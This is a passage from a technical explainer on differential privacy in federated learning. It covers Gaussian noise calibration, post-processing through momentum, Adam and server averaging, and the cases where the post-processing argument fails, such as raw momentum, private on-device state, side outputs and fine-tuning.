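To find the δ that this noise really achieves at ε = 10, take μ = Δ/s = 2/0.881 = 2.27. Then μ/2 = 1.135 and ε/μ = 4.406, and the exact condition gives

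Φ(−3.271) − e¹⁰ · Φ(−5.541) = 0.000535 − 0.000331 = 0.000204.

That is 2.7 times the promised δ. The table gives the same calculation for all three settings. These figures come from the two formulas, and Lim and colleagues do not report them.

| Stated ε | σ from the classical formula | μ | True δ at the stated ε | True ε at the stated δ | Smallest sufficient σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.203 | 0.91 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.46 | 1.948 |
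| 8 | 1.102 | 1.82 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.99 | 1.101 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 2.27 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.59 | 0.922 |

At ε = 4 the formula adds more noise than necessary. The true δ is about eleven times smaller than required, and exact calibration would give the same stated guarantee with 22% less noise variance. At ε = 8 the formula barely holds, since for this δ it fails above ε ≈ 8.05.

At ε = 10 the stated guarantee is false. The noise used gives (10.59, 0.0000761) or (10, 0.000204), and meeting the stated guarantee takes 4.6% more noise. This is a small correction to an already weak guarantee, and it would probably change the measured accuracy very little. The ε = 10 experiments on XING-5000, a job-recommendation dataset with 5,000 users, have the same fault, because their δ of 0.000085 also puts the limit on ε just above 8.

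μ limits how accurately a server operator can tell two reading histories apart from one upload. Suppose the operator considers two histories equally likely, and their clipped gradients are as far apart as possible. After seeing one noised gradient, the operator's best guess is right 68% of the time at a stated ε of 4, 82% at 8 and 87% at 10. Real pairs of histories usually have gradients that are closer together, so the operator would usually do worse. These rates are for one step, and the operator sees 300 noised gradients from each client.

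A mistake in the sensitivity would matter far more than the choice of formula. If the code used a sensitivity of C instead of 2C, μ would double. The true ε per step at the stated δ would be about 8 instead of 4, 20 instead of 8, and 27 instead of 10.

### Other kinds of noise

Balle and Wang's condition gives the least Gaussian noise, but another distribution can need less. Liu and colleagues report that mixing several Gaussians whose centres are Δ apart roughly halves the expected error compared with one exactly calibrated Gaussian. The advantage is largest for ε of 1 or more, but their method works only for one-dimensional outputs.

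The case for Gaussian noise is stronger for vectors with many dimensions, such as gradients. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) finds that Gaussian noise is asymptotically optimal as the dimension grows. It also tests a 2024 method that adds noise along a single random direction and was claimed to need much less of it. In 128 dimensions, with a claimed δ of 0.00001, the method's true δ was between 0.81 and 0.9998 for every ε tested from 0.1 to 8, so it gave almost no protection.

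Gaussian noise also makes the total privacy loss over several steps easy to calculate because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the sum of independent Gaussian losses is again Gaussian.

### A procedure for calibrating one step

1. Decide which inputs the guarantee compares, and work out Δ from that choice and the clipping method. For a whole clipped gradient and any two datasets, Δ = 2C.
2. Choose ε and δ for the step.
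3. Use binary search to find the largest μ that satisfies the exact condition.
4. Set s = Δ/μ and add independent noise from N(0, s²) to every coordinate, including those that are zero.
5. Round s up, never down. In the example at ε = 10, σ = 0.92 is slightly too small and σ = 0.93 is enough.
6. Publish C, Δ, s and δ along with ε, so that readers can recalculate the guarantee.

The search takes a few lines of Python with the SciPy library:

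```
from math import exp
from scipy.stats import norm

def true_delta(mu, eps):
    return (norm.cdf(mu/2 - eps/mu)
            - exp(eps + norm.logcdf(-mu/2 - eps/mu)))

def smallest_s(Delta, eps, delta):
    low, high = 0.0, 1.0
    while true_delta(high, eps) <= delta:
        high *= 2
    for _ in range(60):
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if true_delta(mid, eps) <= delta:
            low = mid
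        else:
            high = mid
    return Delta / low
```

The code multiplies e^ε by the second probability by adding their logarithms, because for large ε, e^ε can overflow and the probability can round to zero. With C = 1, the call `smallest_s(2, 4, 5551**-1.1)` returns about 1.948, as in the table.

Several libraries provide the same calculation. Balle and Wang published Python code that does it in the function `calibrateAnalyticGaussianMechanism`. IBM's diffprivlib has the class `GaussianAnalytic`, while its plain `Gaussian` class uses the classical formula and rejects any ε above 1. In Google's dp_accounting library, `GaussianPrivacyLoss.from_privacy_guarantee` searches for the smallest standard deviation that meets a given ε and δ. All of them take the sensitivity as an argument.

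## Why can momentum, client-side summing and server averaging not weaken the guarantee?

The noise from the previous section protects one gradient when the client adds it. The client then multiplies the noisy gradient by a learning rate and may combine it with earlier ones. The server averages it with other clients' uploads and builds the next model from the result. None of these calculations needs more noise, because they are all post-processing.

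### The theorem and its proof

Let M be a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and let f be any function of M's output that does not read the private data. By the post-processing theorem, f(M(x)) satisfies differential privacy with the same ε and δ.

Suppose first that f is deterministic. Pick any set H of possible results, and let A be the set of all outputs a of M for which f(a) is in H. Then f(M(x)) lands in H exactly when M(x) lands in A, so

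Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ H] = Pr[M(x) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ A] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ H] + δ.

The inequality in the middle is M's own guarantee, which holds for every set of outputs, including A.

If f is randomised, we can write it as f_r, where r is a set of random draws independent of the private data and of M's noise. For each fixed r, f_r is deterministic, so the inequality holds. Averaging both sides over r preserves the inequality because e^ε and δ do not depend on r.

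The theorem holds however hard f is to compute and whatever other information f uses, so it covers an attacker with unlimited computing power and a copy of the public catalogue.

Post-processing can also strengthen a guarantee by discarding information. For example, f might report only whether the noised gradient is positive, in a model with one parameter, C = 1 and s = 2.2, which is roughly the noise that Lim and colleagues use for a stated ε of 4. The two gradients farthest apart, 1 and −1, produce a positive result with probabilities 0.675 and 0.325. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.08, so the sign alone satisfies ε = 0.73 with δ = 0.

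### From one gradient to a whole run

The theorem covers a single release, but a client makes many during training. The client also computes each new gradient at a model that depends on its earlier uploads, so information about its data flows to the server and back.

Behnia and colleagues prove a lemma covering this loop. Whenever the server asks a client for an update, the model it sends is a function of the other clients' data, the random choices of the server and the other clients, and this client's earlier noised uploads, so this client's data can affect the model only through those uploads.

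The proof is by induction on the server's models. The initial model does not depend on anyone's data. Suppose the current model depends only on the client's earlier noised uploads and the other clients' data and noise. The server forms the next model by adding the average of the updates it receives to the current one. The other clients compute their updates from the current model, their own data and their own noise. If the client in question took part, its update is one of its noised uploads. The next model therefore also depends only on that client's noised uploads so far and the other clients' data and noise.

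By the lemma, the client's next batch and noise are also independent of everything the server has seen. Given this history, we can therefore treat the next upload as a single noised gradient at a known model. The per-step guarantee applies to this upload because clipping limits the gradient at every model. The guarantees of successive steps then add up by composition, which a later section covers.

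This argument does not require the server to average honestly, so the bound also covers a dishonest server. Such a server could, for example, send the same model 300 times and average the replies, which would reduce the noise to about s/17. The total guarantee already allows for this because it covers 300 releases.

### Scaling and summing on the client

Multiplying the noised gradient by the learning rate η scales the gradient and the noise equally. With η = 0.05, the noise on the parameters has a standard deviation of only 0.05s, but the protection is the same. In the recommender, the client uploads Q − ηG̃. The server sent Q and knows η, so it can recover G̃ from the upload, which therefore reveals exactly as much as the noised gradient.

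A client may also take K noised steps and upload only the result. Its upload contains the sum of K noised gradients, with noise of standard deviation √K · s on each coordinate. By the theorem, the sum reveals no more than the K noised gradients would if the client uploaded them separately. But it can reveal more than a single noised gradient would, so the per-step ε does not apply to the upload as a whole.

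Suppose two reading histories give clipped gradients that point in opposite directions at every step. The sums over K steps then differ by 2CK, and the privacy ratio is 2CK/(√K · s) = √K · μ. Composition gives the same ratio for K separate releases, so in this worst case summing adds no privacy.

The average user of the recommender takes one step per round, but a user with 100 saved articles has 600 examples, which make three batches and so three noised steps. At a stated ε of 4, one step has an actual ε of 3.5, but this user's three-step upload has ε = 6.7 at the same δ.

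### Momentum

Momentum replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones. The client or the server keeps a vector m and updates it at every step by

m ← βm + (1 − β)g̃,

where g̃ is the noised gradient and β is a constant, often 0.9. The model then moves by −ηm. Because m starts at zero, after t steps it equals

m = (1 − β)(g̃_t + β·g̃_{t−1} + β²·g̃_{t−2} + …).

The noise draws are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

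Var = (1 − β)² · s² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = s² · (1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = s² · (1 − β)/(1 + β).

At β = 0.9 the variance is s²/19, and the standard deviation is 0.23s.

Momentum does not change the guarantee for the run. Anyone who sees every momentum vector m_t can recover each noised gradient as (m_t − β·m_{t−1})/(1 − β), so the sequence of momentum vectors contains the same information as the sequence of noised gradients.

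A single momentum vector reveals more than a single noised gradient. If two histories give opposite clipped gradients at every step, their momentum vectors are 2C apart, just as two single gradients would be, but the noise is 4.4 times smaller. At a stated ε of 4, an operator would correctly guess which of the two histories was real about 98% of the time from one momentum vector, compared with 68% from one noised gradient. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the momentum vector reveals no more than all the noised gradients that went into it, taken together.

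Nor does momentum keep noise out of the model. The noise from a given step enters m with weight 1 − β, the next m with weight (1 − β)β, and so on. After n steps the model has received a total share of 1 − βⁿ of it, which approaches 1. The noise variance in each weight after T steps is therefore

η²s² · [(1 − β)² + (1 − β²)² + … + (1 − β^T)²].

Without momentum it is η²s²T. For a run of 300 steps the figures are:

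| β | Noise variance in m | Noise variance in each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | s² | 300 η²s² |
| 0.5 | s²/3 | 298 η²s² |
| 0.9 | s²/19 | 286 η²s² |
| 0.99 | s²/199 | 161 η²s² |

At β = 0.9, momentum reduces the noise in the momentum vector m by 95%, but the noise in the weights by 5%. Successive momentum vectors share most of their noise, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. These figures leave out how later gradients respond to the shifted weights.

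The figure for β = 0.99 is lower because momentum delays both the noise and the gradient, and much of each has not reached the weights by step 300. If the true gradient were constant, the model would have moved 69% as far as without momentum, while the standard deviation of its noise would be 73% as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio would be slightly worse.

### Adam and the bias from squared noise

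Adam, the default optimiser for many neural networks, keeps a second running average, v, of the squared gradient in each coordinate. It moves each coordinate by

−η · m̂/(√v̂ + γ),

where γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Dividing by √v̂ evens out the steps. A coordinate with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large steady gradient.

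Feeding noised gradients into Adam is post-processing, but the noise inflates v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. If the clipped gradient in one coordinate is g and the noise z has mean zero and variance s², the average value of (g + z)² is g² + s², so v is too large by s² on average. The noise averages out of m, the running average of gradients, because its mean is zero.

Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, measured how much the noise inflates v̂, Adam's second-moment estimate. They trained a language model to classify sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, with a clipping norm of 0.1 and batches of 256. The noise on the mean gradient had a variance s² of 2.44 × 10⁻⁸. After 10,000 steps, the median v̂ was 2.46 × 10⁻⁸, about 60,000 times the 4.1 × 10⁻¹³ it would have been without noise.

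With such noise, √v̂ is close to s in nearly every coordinate, so dividing by it only rescales the learning rate, and private Adam behaves like plain momentum. A coordinate with a steady gradient of 0.1s moves by 0.1η, and one with a gradient of 3s moves by 0.95η, where ordinary Adam would move both by η. Tang and colleagues trained a model with plain momentum and a matching learning-rate schedule, and its training loss followed that of private Adam almost exactly.

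Their correction subtracts the known bias:

step = −η · m̂/√max(v̂ − s², γ′).

Subtracting s² from v̂ does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because s is a public setting. The floor γ′ is needed because v̂ is a noisy estimate, so v̂ − s² can be negative.

That estimation error limits what the correction can recover. The square of a Gaussian draw has a standard deviation of √2 · s². Averaging with v's constant of 0.999 reduces this to about 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, still nearly 2,000 times the true median of v̂. In Tang and colleagues' example, at least half of the corrected values were exactly at the floor of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. For those coordinates, the floor set the step size regardless of the gradient's history.

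On SNLI, at a total ε of about 7, the correction raised private Adam's accuracy from 52.6% to 56.1%. At ε of about 1, the corrected version reached 45.2%, but ordinary private gradient descent reached 48.0%. Gradient descent also beat both versions of Adam on the image dataset CIFAR-10 at every ε tested. Tang and colleagues recommend the correction for tasks where Adam beats gradient descent in non-private training. Longer running averages, which smooth out more noise, did not bring a similar improvement.

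In later experiments, Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut (2026), in *DP-MacAdam*, found that the corrected version did worse than plain private Adam at every noise level they tried, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. At their highest noise level on MNIST, its accuracy was 84.0%, against 91.7% for plain private Adam. However, they used the same learning rate for both methods, whereas Tang and colleagues tuned it separately for each. The correction shrinks the denominator and so lengthens the steps. In the SNLI example, a typical step became about seven times as long, so a learning rate that suits plain private Adam may be far too high for the corrected version.

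Tasnim and colleagues also use noised gradients to prepare the next private step. Before clipping a new gradient, their method subtracts a running mean and divides each coordinate by a running scale. It then clips the result to length 1, adds noise, and reverses the transformation. The mean and scale come only from earlier noised gradients, so computing them is post-processing, and clipping gives the same sensitivity whatever their values. Tasnim and colleagues give this sensitivity as 1/B for a batch of B records, which, as with PAC-DP, is half the correct value if one record replaces another.

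The method gained 0.3 percentage points over private Adam on MNIST at the lowest noise level, and 0.5 points on CIFAR-10. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, it lost 1.4 points. It needs no clipping norm, but it needs lower and upper bounds on the estimated variance, which Tasnim and colleagues set differently for the two datasets.

### Averaging the weights

The server or the client can use the average of the models from many steps instead of the final model. These models are all functions of noised gradients, so averaging them is post-processing.

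The effect of averaging on noise depends on the stage of training. The noise from step j is in every later model, so it enters the average of T models with weight (T − j + 1)/T. For T = 300, the noise variance in each parameter of the averaged model is about 100η²s², a third of that in the final model, so the standard deviation is 58% as large. But if the model is still moving steadily towards a better solution, the averaged model has travelled only half as far as the final one, so averaging over this stage reduces progress by a larger proportion than noise.

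Near the best solution the calculation changes, because the gradient keeps pulling the model back while the noise pushes it in random directions. If each step closes 10% of one weight's distance to its best value, averaging the last 200 models gives that weight about 9% of the noise variance it has in the final model. This favours averaging only the later part of a run.

### Removing noise on purpose

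Whoever receives a noised gradient knows the exact noise distribution and can use it to estimate the original gradient. Balle and Wang recommend doing this after calibrating the noise, and they collect several methods from the statistics literature.

The James–Stein estimator shrinks the whole vector towards zero. For a noised vector y with d coordinates, where d is at least 3, it returns

(1 − (d − 2)s²/‖y‖²) · y.

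Pure noise has a squared length of about ds². The estimator shrinks y almost to zero when ‖y‖² is close to that, because y is then mostly noise, and barely changes y when ‖y‖² is much larger.

Suppose the true coordinates behave like draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance w². The expected squared error is then

ds² · (1 − ((d − 2)/d) · s²/(w² + s²)),

compared with ds² without shrinking. Balle and Wang print the square of (d − 2)/d in this formula, which overstates the error slightly, but the difference vanishes when d is large. When the signal is as strong as the noise (w = s), shrinking halves the error.

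The signal is much weaker in the recommender. At a stated ε of 4, the noise on one upload has a length of about 2,050C, while the clipped gradient's length is at most C. The James–Stein multiplier would almost always be within 0.005 of zero, and would be negative about half the time. The best estimate of a single client's gradient is close to zero.

Even with weaker noise, the estimator would do little for training, because it multiplies every coordinate by the same number, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate for that step.

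Soft-thresholding moves each coordinate separately towards zero by s√(2 ln d), and sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that. Balle and Wang show that this works well when only a few coordinates of the true vector matter, as in the recommender, where most rows of the gradient are zero. But with 869,376 coordinates, the threshold for one upload is 11.5C, and no coordinate of a clipped gradient can exceed C. For the average of all 5,551 uploads, the threshold is 0.15C, which at most 41 coordinates of the average clipped gradient could exceed.

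Other methods use the order of the steps. The true gradient usually changes slowly between steps, while the noise is new each time, so a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and suppresses fast ones, removes more noise than signal. Momentum is the simplest such filter, but if the gradient changes by r per step, its output m lags behind by rβ/(1 − β), or 9r at β = 0.9.

A Kalman filter sets the weight on each new observation according to how large the noise is relative to the expected drift. For a single coordinate that follows a random walk, its update has the same form as momentum. If the noise has standard deviation s and the drift per step has standard deviation s/10, the weight on the new gradient settles at 0.095, which corresponds to β = 0.905, and the remaining error variance is 0.095s². The usual β = 0.9 is therefore close to optimal at this ratio, and a longer average is better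 when the noise is stronger.

Filtering improves the estimate of the current gradient, which helps an optimiser such as Adam that relies on that estimate. It reduces the noise in the weights much less. Any fixed filter that passes a constant gradient at full strength eventually passes each noise draw at full strength too, as momentum does.

### Averaging and broadcasting on the server

When the server averages m uploads, the clients' independent noise partly cancels, and its standard deviation falls from s on one upload to s/√m on the average. This is the main reason federated training with local noise works. With all 5,551 users in each round, the noise on the average is about 75 times smaller than on one upload.

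The server in Lim and colleagues' system does more than average the uploaded tables. For each user, it fits a linear map from 300 article features to that user's uploaded table by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients). It also trains a neural network, shared by all users, to reproduce the averaged table from the same features. The user's starting table for the next round is the mean of the two predictions. All of this is post-processing even though the server reads the article features, because those are its own data and contain nothing about what the user saved.

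The regression also removes noise, because it replaces a table of 869,376 numbers with a map of 19,200. Without the penalty and the nonlinear function applied to the map's output, the fitted table would keep only 300/13,584, or 2.2%, of the squared length of the noise. It would also lose any part of the user's preferences that the 300 features cannot express.

### A stronger guarantee for outsiders

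The server's own view includes every upload before averaging, so averaging does not improve the guarantee against its operator. Someone who sees only the averaged model learns less. Changing one client's data moves the average of m clipped gradients by at most 2C/m, and the noise on that average is s/√m. The privacy ratio is therefore

(2C/m) / (s/√m) = μ/√m.

*Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Auddy, Peng and Paul, 2026) proves this for a whole run with a record-level guarantee. In its basic algorithm, each client sends one noised gradient in each of K rounds. Client i holds n_i records with gradients of length at most B, and adds noise with standard deviation 2B√K/(μn_i). The run then has a privacy ratio of μ against the server and μ/√m against a third party.

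The proof weights each client by its number of records, which cancels the n_i in the noise, so every client adds the same amount of noise to the average. The algorithm also permits other weights, but with them at least one client gets less than the full factor of √m.

For the recommender's 5,551 users at a stated ε of 4, the factor of 75 would reduce the ε of one step from 3.5 to about 0.026 for an outsider who sees only the average. Few observers see only the average. The table that the server sends back to a user depends partly on that user's own upload, so an eavesdropper on that connection gets more information, and only the weaker guarantee applies.

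Other users receive predictions from the shared network, which the server trained on the average. But each user knows their own noise and can subtract it. If k clients pool their knowledge, the factor falls to √(m − k). If half of the 5,551 users did so, the factor would fall from 75 to 53.

The gain is also harder to prove when clients take several local steps between uploads, because their models diverge and each client's noise affects its own later gradients before the server averages anything. For this case, Auddy and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss (a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point) and a suitably small learning rate. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so the proof of the √m factor does not cover neural networks when clients take more than one step per round.

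## When does the post-processing argument fail?

Post-processing covers a computation only if all its information about the client's data comes from noised outputs. An operation needs no additional noise if it reads neither the private data nor anything computed from that data without noise.

If it reads either, the result can still be private, but the client must clip it and add noise before releasing it. The noise must be calibrated to a sensitivity that accounts for all the raw data used to compute the result. In several of the cases below, the client does add noise, but the amount is calibrated for a single gradient and not for the vector it releases.

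The post-processing argument does not depend on where the operation runs. In one mode of Lim and colleagues' recommender, the server fits a user's linear map, sends it to the client for storage, and receives it back in a later round. The map still passes the test while the client stores it, because the server computed it from the noised upload and its own article features.

### Momentum built from raw gradients

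Suppose a client reverses the order in the previous section and computes momentum before adding noise. It accumulates clipped gradients in a momentum vector and adds noise only to the copy it uploads. The post-processing argument doesn't apply because the momentum is computed from gradients without noise, so the client has to calibrate the noise to the sensitivity of the whole momentum vector.

Many programs, including PyTorch's standard gradient descent, compute momentum as m ← βm + ḡ, without the factor 1 − β on the new gradient. Take a record-level guarantee with per-example clipping and a fixed batch size B, and replace one record. Composition compares the two versions of the client given the same earlier uploads, so both compute their gradients at the same models. Each mean gradient then differs by at most 2C/B, but the differences pile up in the momentum vector. After t steps they reach

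(2C/B) · (1 + β + … + β^(t−1)) = (2C/B) · (1 − β^t)/(1 − β),

which grows towards 1/(1 − β) times the bound for one step. With C = 1, B = 100 and β = 0.9, the difference is at most 0.02 after one step and 0.13 after ten, and it approaches 0.2.

A client that sets its noise for 0.02 can therefore end up with a privacy ratio μ ten times as large as intended. If it aimed for μ = 0.5, an observer choosing between two equally likely candidates for the record should guess right at most 60% of the time from one upload. At μ = 5, that limit rises to 99%.

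When the new gradient is weighted by 1 − β, the momentum vector is a weighted average of gradients, and one record changes it by at most 2C/B. Noise with the usual standard deviation s is then enough for each upload. But a client that reduces the standard deviation to (1 − β)s because of that weight makes the same tenfold error.

The simplest repair is to add noise to each gradient before computing the momentum. The client can also keep the raw momentum and scale the noise to the larger bound. Over a long run, both methods add about the same amount of noise to the weights, because the draws added to the momentum are ten times as large, while each draw added to a gradient enters the weights about ten times over.

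Another fix is to clip the whole momentum vector to length C just before adding noise, which restores a sensitivity of 2C for any β. This suits a client-level guarantee. For a record-level guarantee, however, the sensitivity is no longer divided by B, and the example above would need ten times as much noise as the bound of 0.2 requires.

### Private state that stays on the device

Lim and colleagues' client adds no noise when it trains the user embedding, a vector of 64 numbers that describes the user, or the scoring network that predicts which articles the user will like. Both stay on the device, but the client keeps them from round to round, and they affect every later gradient for the article table.

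Two reading histories may produce very different embeddings and therefore very different gradients. This is harmless under the client-level guarantee because any two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C in norm. The gradient is not post-processing of a privatized output, so its protection comes from clipping and noise.

The same private state would invalidate a record-level bound of 2C/B. In the update rule of Behnia and colleagues, each clipped gradient depends only on the model the server sent and on one example, so replacing one record changes only one term of the mean. A private embedding depends on all the client's records, so if the gradients also depend on it, replacing one record can change every term.

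Suppose the embedding is a single number e, and an article's score is e times the article's row, which is also a single number. The gradient for a saved article is then proportional to e. If replacing one record flips the sign of e, the gradients of all the saved articles reverse. In a network whose examples share parameters, the mean can move by up to 2C, which for a batch of 256 is 256 times the claimed bound. Only the first step is safe, because the embedding has not yet learned anything from the data.

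*Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) has this problem in a less obvious form. It describes a model trained on chest radiographs while the hospitals' labelling tasks change over time. To keep the model from forgetting earlier findings, each hospital stores up to 20 "prototypes" per finding, which are feature vectors computed from earlier radiographs, and adds a penalty on forgetting them to the training loss. The hospital clips each example's gradient to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1 to the sum. That amount suits a change in one example's gradient. But an old radiograph that shifted a prototype affects the gradient of every new example. Each clipped gradient can change by up to 2, so with batches of 32 the sum could in the worst case move by 64.

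Sinhal and colleagues already add noise to the prototype averages they send to the server. The post-processing argument would hold if the local loss also used only noised prototypes.

In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026), the clients are industrial sites that train a fault classifier. Each client keeps a local number, λ, that controls how strongly training guards against errors in the data. λ never leaves the site, but the next update starts from it, so the client adds noise to λ as well as to the model. The total privacy guarantee is calculated as if the client had released both. Every quantity carried into the next round is then either noised or computed from noised quantities, so the bound for one changed record holds in every round.

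In their experiments, the extra protection raises the noise on the model by only 2.6%, because λ receives 5% of the squared per-round ε and the model receives the other 95%.

### Control variates and error feedback

Clients with different data move their models in different directions during local training. SCAFFOLD, a federated method designed for this problem, corrects each local step with two "control variates", a vector cᵢ that estimates client i's usual gradient and the average c of these vectors over the clients. Each step uses the client's gradient plus c − cᵢ, which steers it towards the common direction.

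If the client computed its control variate cᵢ from raw gradients, unprotected information would reach the server both in cᵢ and in the model corrected with it. *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut, 2021) avoids this with DP-SCAFFOLD, in which the client clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the mean before anything else uses it. The new cᵢ is the average of the round's K noised gradients, so computing it is post-processing.

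The client can therefore add the correction after clipping, without limiting the correction's length. Noble and colleagues prove that DP-SCAFFOLD gives the same privacy as private federated averaging with the same noise. The client also uploads the change in cᵢ, but the server could calculate this from the change in the model and the previous round's control variates.

The initial values of cᵢ also need noise. In a "warm-start" version, each client spends the first rounds computing these values from K noised gradients, without updating the model.

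Error feedback addresses a different problem, that clipping can stop training altogether. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) repeats a known example with two clients whose losses are (x − 3)²/2 and (x + 3)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 0. At x = 1 the gradients are −2 and 4, which clip to −1 and 1 when C = 1. The clipped gradients average to zero, so the model stays at x = 1.

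With error feedback, each client keeps a running estimate of its own gradient. It clips only the difference between the gradient and the estimate, sends the result, and adds it to the estimate. Over several rounds the estimate catches up with the gradient, and clipping stops distorting the update.

Clip21-SGD2M, the method of Islamov and colleagues, builds both this estimate and a momentum vector from raw gradients, so post-processing does not apply. The client clips the difference between the two and adds noise only to this clipped message. Before noise, the message has length at most C whatever the private vectors contain, so the sensitivity is 2C, which matches the noise formula in their proof. Their definition compares datasets that differ in one sample, but the bound covers any two datasets, so the proof supports a stronger guarantee than they state.

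The raw vectors help training. The estimate lets the method converge even when clients' data differ arbitrarily, and the momentum averages out the randomness of small batches. But they prevent the method from using amplification by subsampling. If each example has only a probability q of entering a batch, an observer cannot be sure that it took part, and ordinary private training can reduce the noise to roughly q times its original level. In Clip21-SGD2M, an example still influences the private vectors after it has left the batch, so Islamov and colleagues rule out this reduction. In their experiment on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, each of 25 clients holds 2,400 images and uses batches of 64, so amplification could in theory cut the noise to about a thirty-seventh.

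Islamov and colleagues also test a variant that clips each example's gradient and adds noise before computing the momentum vector. Both private vectors then pass the test, and amplification is available again. But clipping each example's gradient biases the momentum, and they leave a convergence proof for this variant to future work.

### Side outputs

A client's upload can reveal more than the gradient. In the recommender, the number of local steps depends on how many articles the user saved. Up to 42 articles fit into one batch, 43 to 85 need two, and 86 to 128 need three. The noise variance in the upload is proportional to the number of steps. Because the upload has 869,376 coordinates, the server can estimate that variance to within about 0.15% and determine the number of batches with near certainty.

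A client-level guarantee has to cover both a user with 42 saved articles and a user with 43, but the server can tell their uploads apart because the per-step guarantee protects the contents of each step, not the number of steps. Giving every client the same number of steps fixes this. A client with fewer batches can fill the remaining steps with a zero gradient and fresh noise.

Dataset size often leaks more directly. Sinhal and colleagues weight each hospital's model by its number of training images, as federated averaging normally does. The exact count is harmless if the guarantee compares datasets of equal size, where one record replaces another, but it reveals the change if the guarantee covers adding or removing a record. Using equal weights, as Lim and colleagues do, avoids the problem, and so does adding noise to the count.

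Clients may also report their training loss so that the server can monitor progress. The loss is computed from the raw data, so noise on the gradients does not protect it. The client has to clip each example's loss, add noise to the average, and count the report as another release.

Batch normalisation is common in image networks, including the standard form of the ResNet-50 that Sinhal and colleagues train. It rescales each example by the mean and variance of the batch and keeps running averages of both. These averages are part of the model but not of its gradient, so a client that uploads the whole model sends them without noise. The layer also makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch, which breaks the bound on one record's influence. Group normalisation avoids both problems by rescaling each example using only its own values.

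Preparing the data can cause a similar problem. Hernandez and colleagues scale each sensor reading to between 0 and 1, using the minimum and maximum in the training data. If one record holds the maximum, replacing it can change the scaled values of all the others. Their sensitivity proof does not cover this change because it compares datasets that differ in one record after scaling. Scaling by fixed limits, such as the sensor's specified range, would avoid the problem.

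Early stopping leaks information when a client ends training as soon as its error on held-out data stops falling, because the stopping time depends on those data. Settings chosen from validation results leak information in the same way. Sinhal and colleagues hold back 10% of patients for validation and use the results to choose the strength of their penalties, so these patients' images influence the published settings without any added noise. Fixing the schedule in advance or tuning on public data removes the dependence. A clipping norm chosen from raw gradients raises the same issue, discussed in a later section.

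Whether a device participates can also reveal something about its data. Hernandez and colleagues say that they protect the records at a site but do not hide whether the site takes part. That is reasonable if the schedule does not depend on the data. But if a phone joins a round only after its user has saved a new article, joining reveals that the user saved one. The phone can instead join on a fixed schedule and send a noised zero gradient when it has nothing new.

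### Fine-tuning on the raw data

A model trained with noise is often less accurate than its owner would like, and a few more training steps on the original data would improve it. Those steps use the private data again, so the post-processing theorem no longer covers the result.

The noise in the starting model gives no protection against someone who already has that model. If a client starts from w̃, takes one step with learning rate η and gradient g, and publishes w = w̃ − ηg, a recipient who knows w̃ and η can recover g exactly as (w̃ − w)/η. Keeping w̃ secret helps only for a while, because training gradually removes the noise. If each step closes 10% of a weight's distance to its best value on the client's data, only about 0.5% of the original noise remains after 50 steps.

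A fine-tuned model that stays on the device reveals nothing, and neither does the recommender's scoring network. Their outputs can still reveal data if the app sends them out. For example, if an app ranks articles on the device but then requests the full text of the top ten from the server, the request releases a function of the raw data. To publish a fine-tuned model, the client must also clip and add noise during the fine-tuning steps, and count those steps towards the total privacy guarantee.

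The post-processing argument also fails when a client uses its raw data to choose among noised results. If a client draws the noise ten times and uploads the version that best fits its own data, the guarantee for one draw no longer applies.

### A checklist for "by post-processing, the guarantee is preserved"

1. What leaves the client? Include counts, losses, layer statistics, requests to the server and the fact of taking part, as well as the gradient or model.
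2. Does each of these depend on the data only through noised values? If so, the sentence is correct.
3. Does the noise enter before or after momentum and other corrections? If after, look for a sensitivity bound on the complete vector.
4. Does the client carry raw state from one step to the next? A bound of 2C survives this if the client clips the whole vector last. A bound divided by the batch size does not.
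5. Do the number of steps, the stopping time or the schedule of participation depend on the data?
6. Did anyone use raw data to choose the scaling, the clipping norm or the training settings?
7. Does any training or selection use the raw data after the last noise?
8. Which guarantee does the sentence preserve? If the result draws on many noised gradients, it is the total guarantee for all of them, and not the ε of one step.

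## What do the per-step guarantees add up to over a whole run?

The average user of the recommender uploads 300 noised gradients during training. For each one, the client computes a new gradient from the user's saved articles, clips it, and adds new noise. Every upload after the first uses the articles again, not only the earlier uploads, so post-processing does not cover it and its privacy loss adds to the total.

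*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health insurance and can see how many employees are in cancer treatment. No single count identifies anyone, but if the count rises just after one employee takes a day off for a medical appointment, comparing the counts before and after reveals the diagnosis. Adding noise to each count hides a change of one, but an employer that could request the same count hundreds of times could average out the noise.

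Lim and colleagues add noise to prevent a similar comparison across rounds, but they report only a per-step ε and no total for the run.

### Adding up ε

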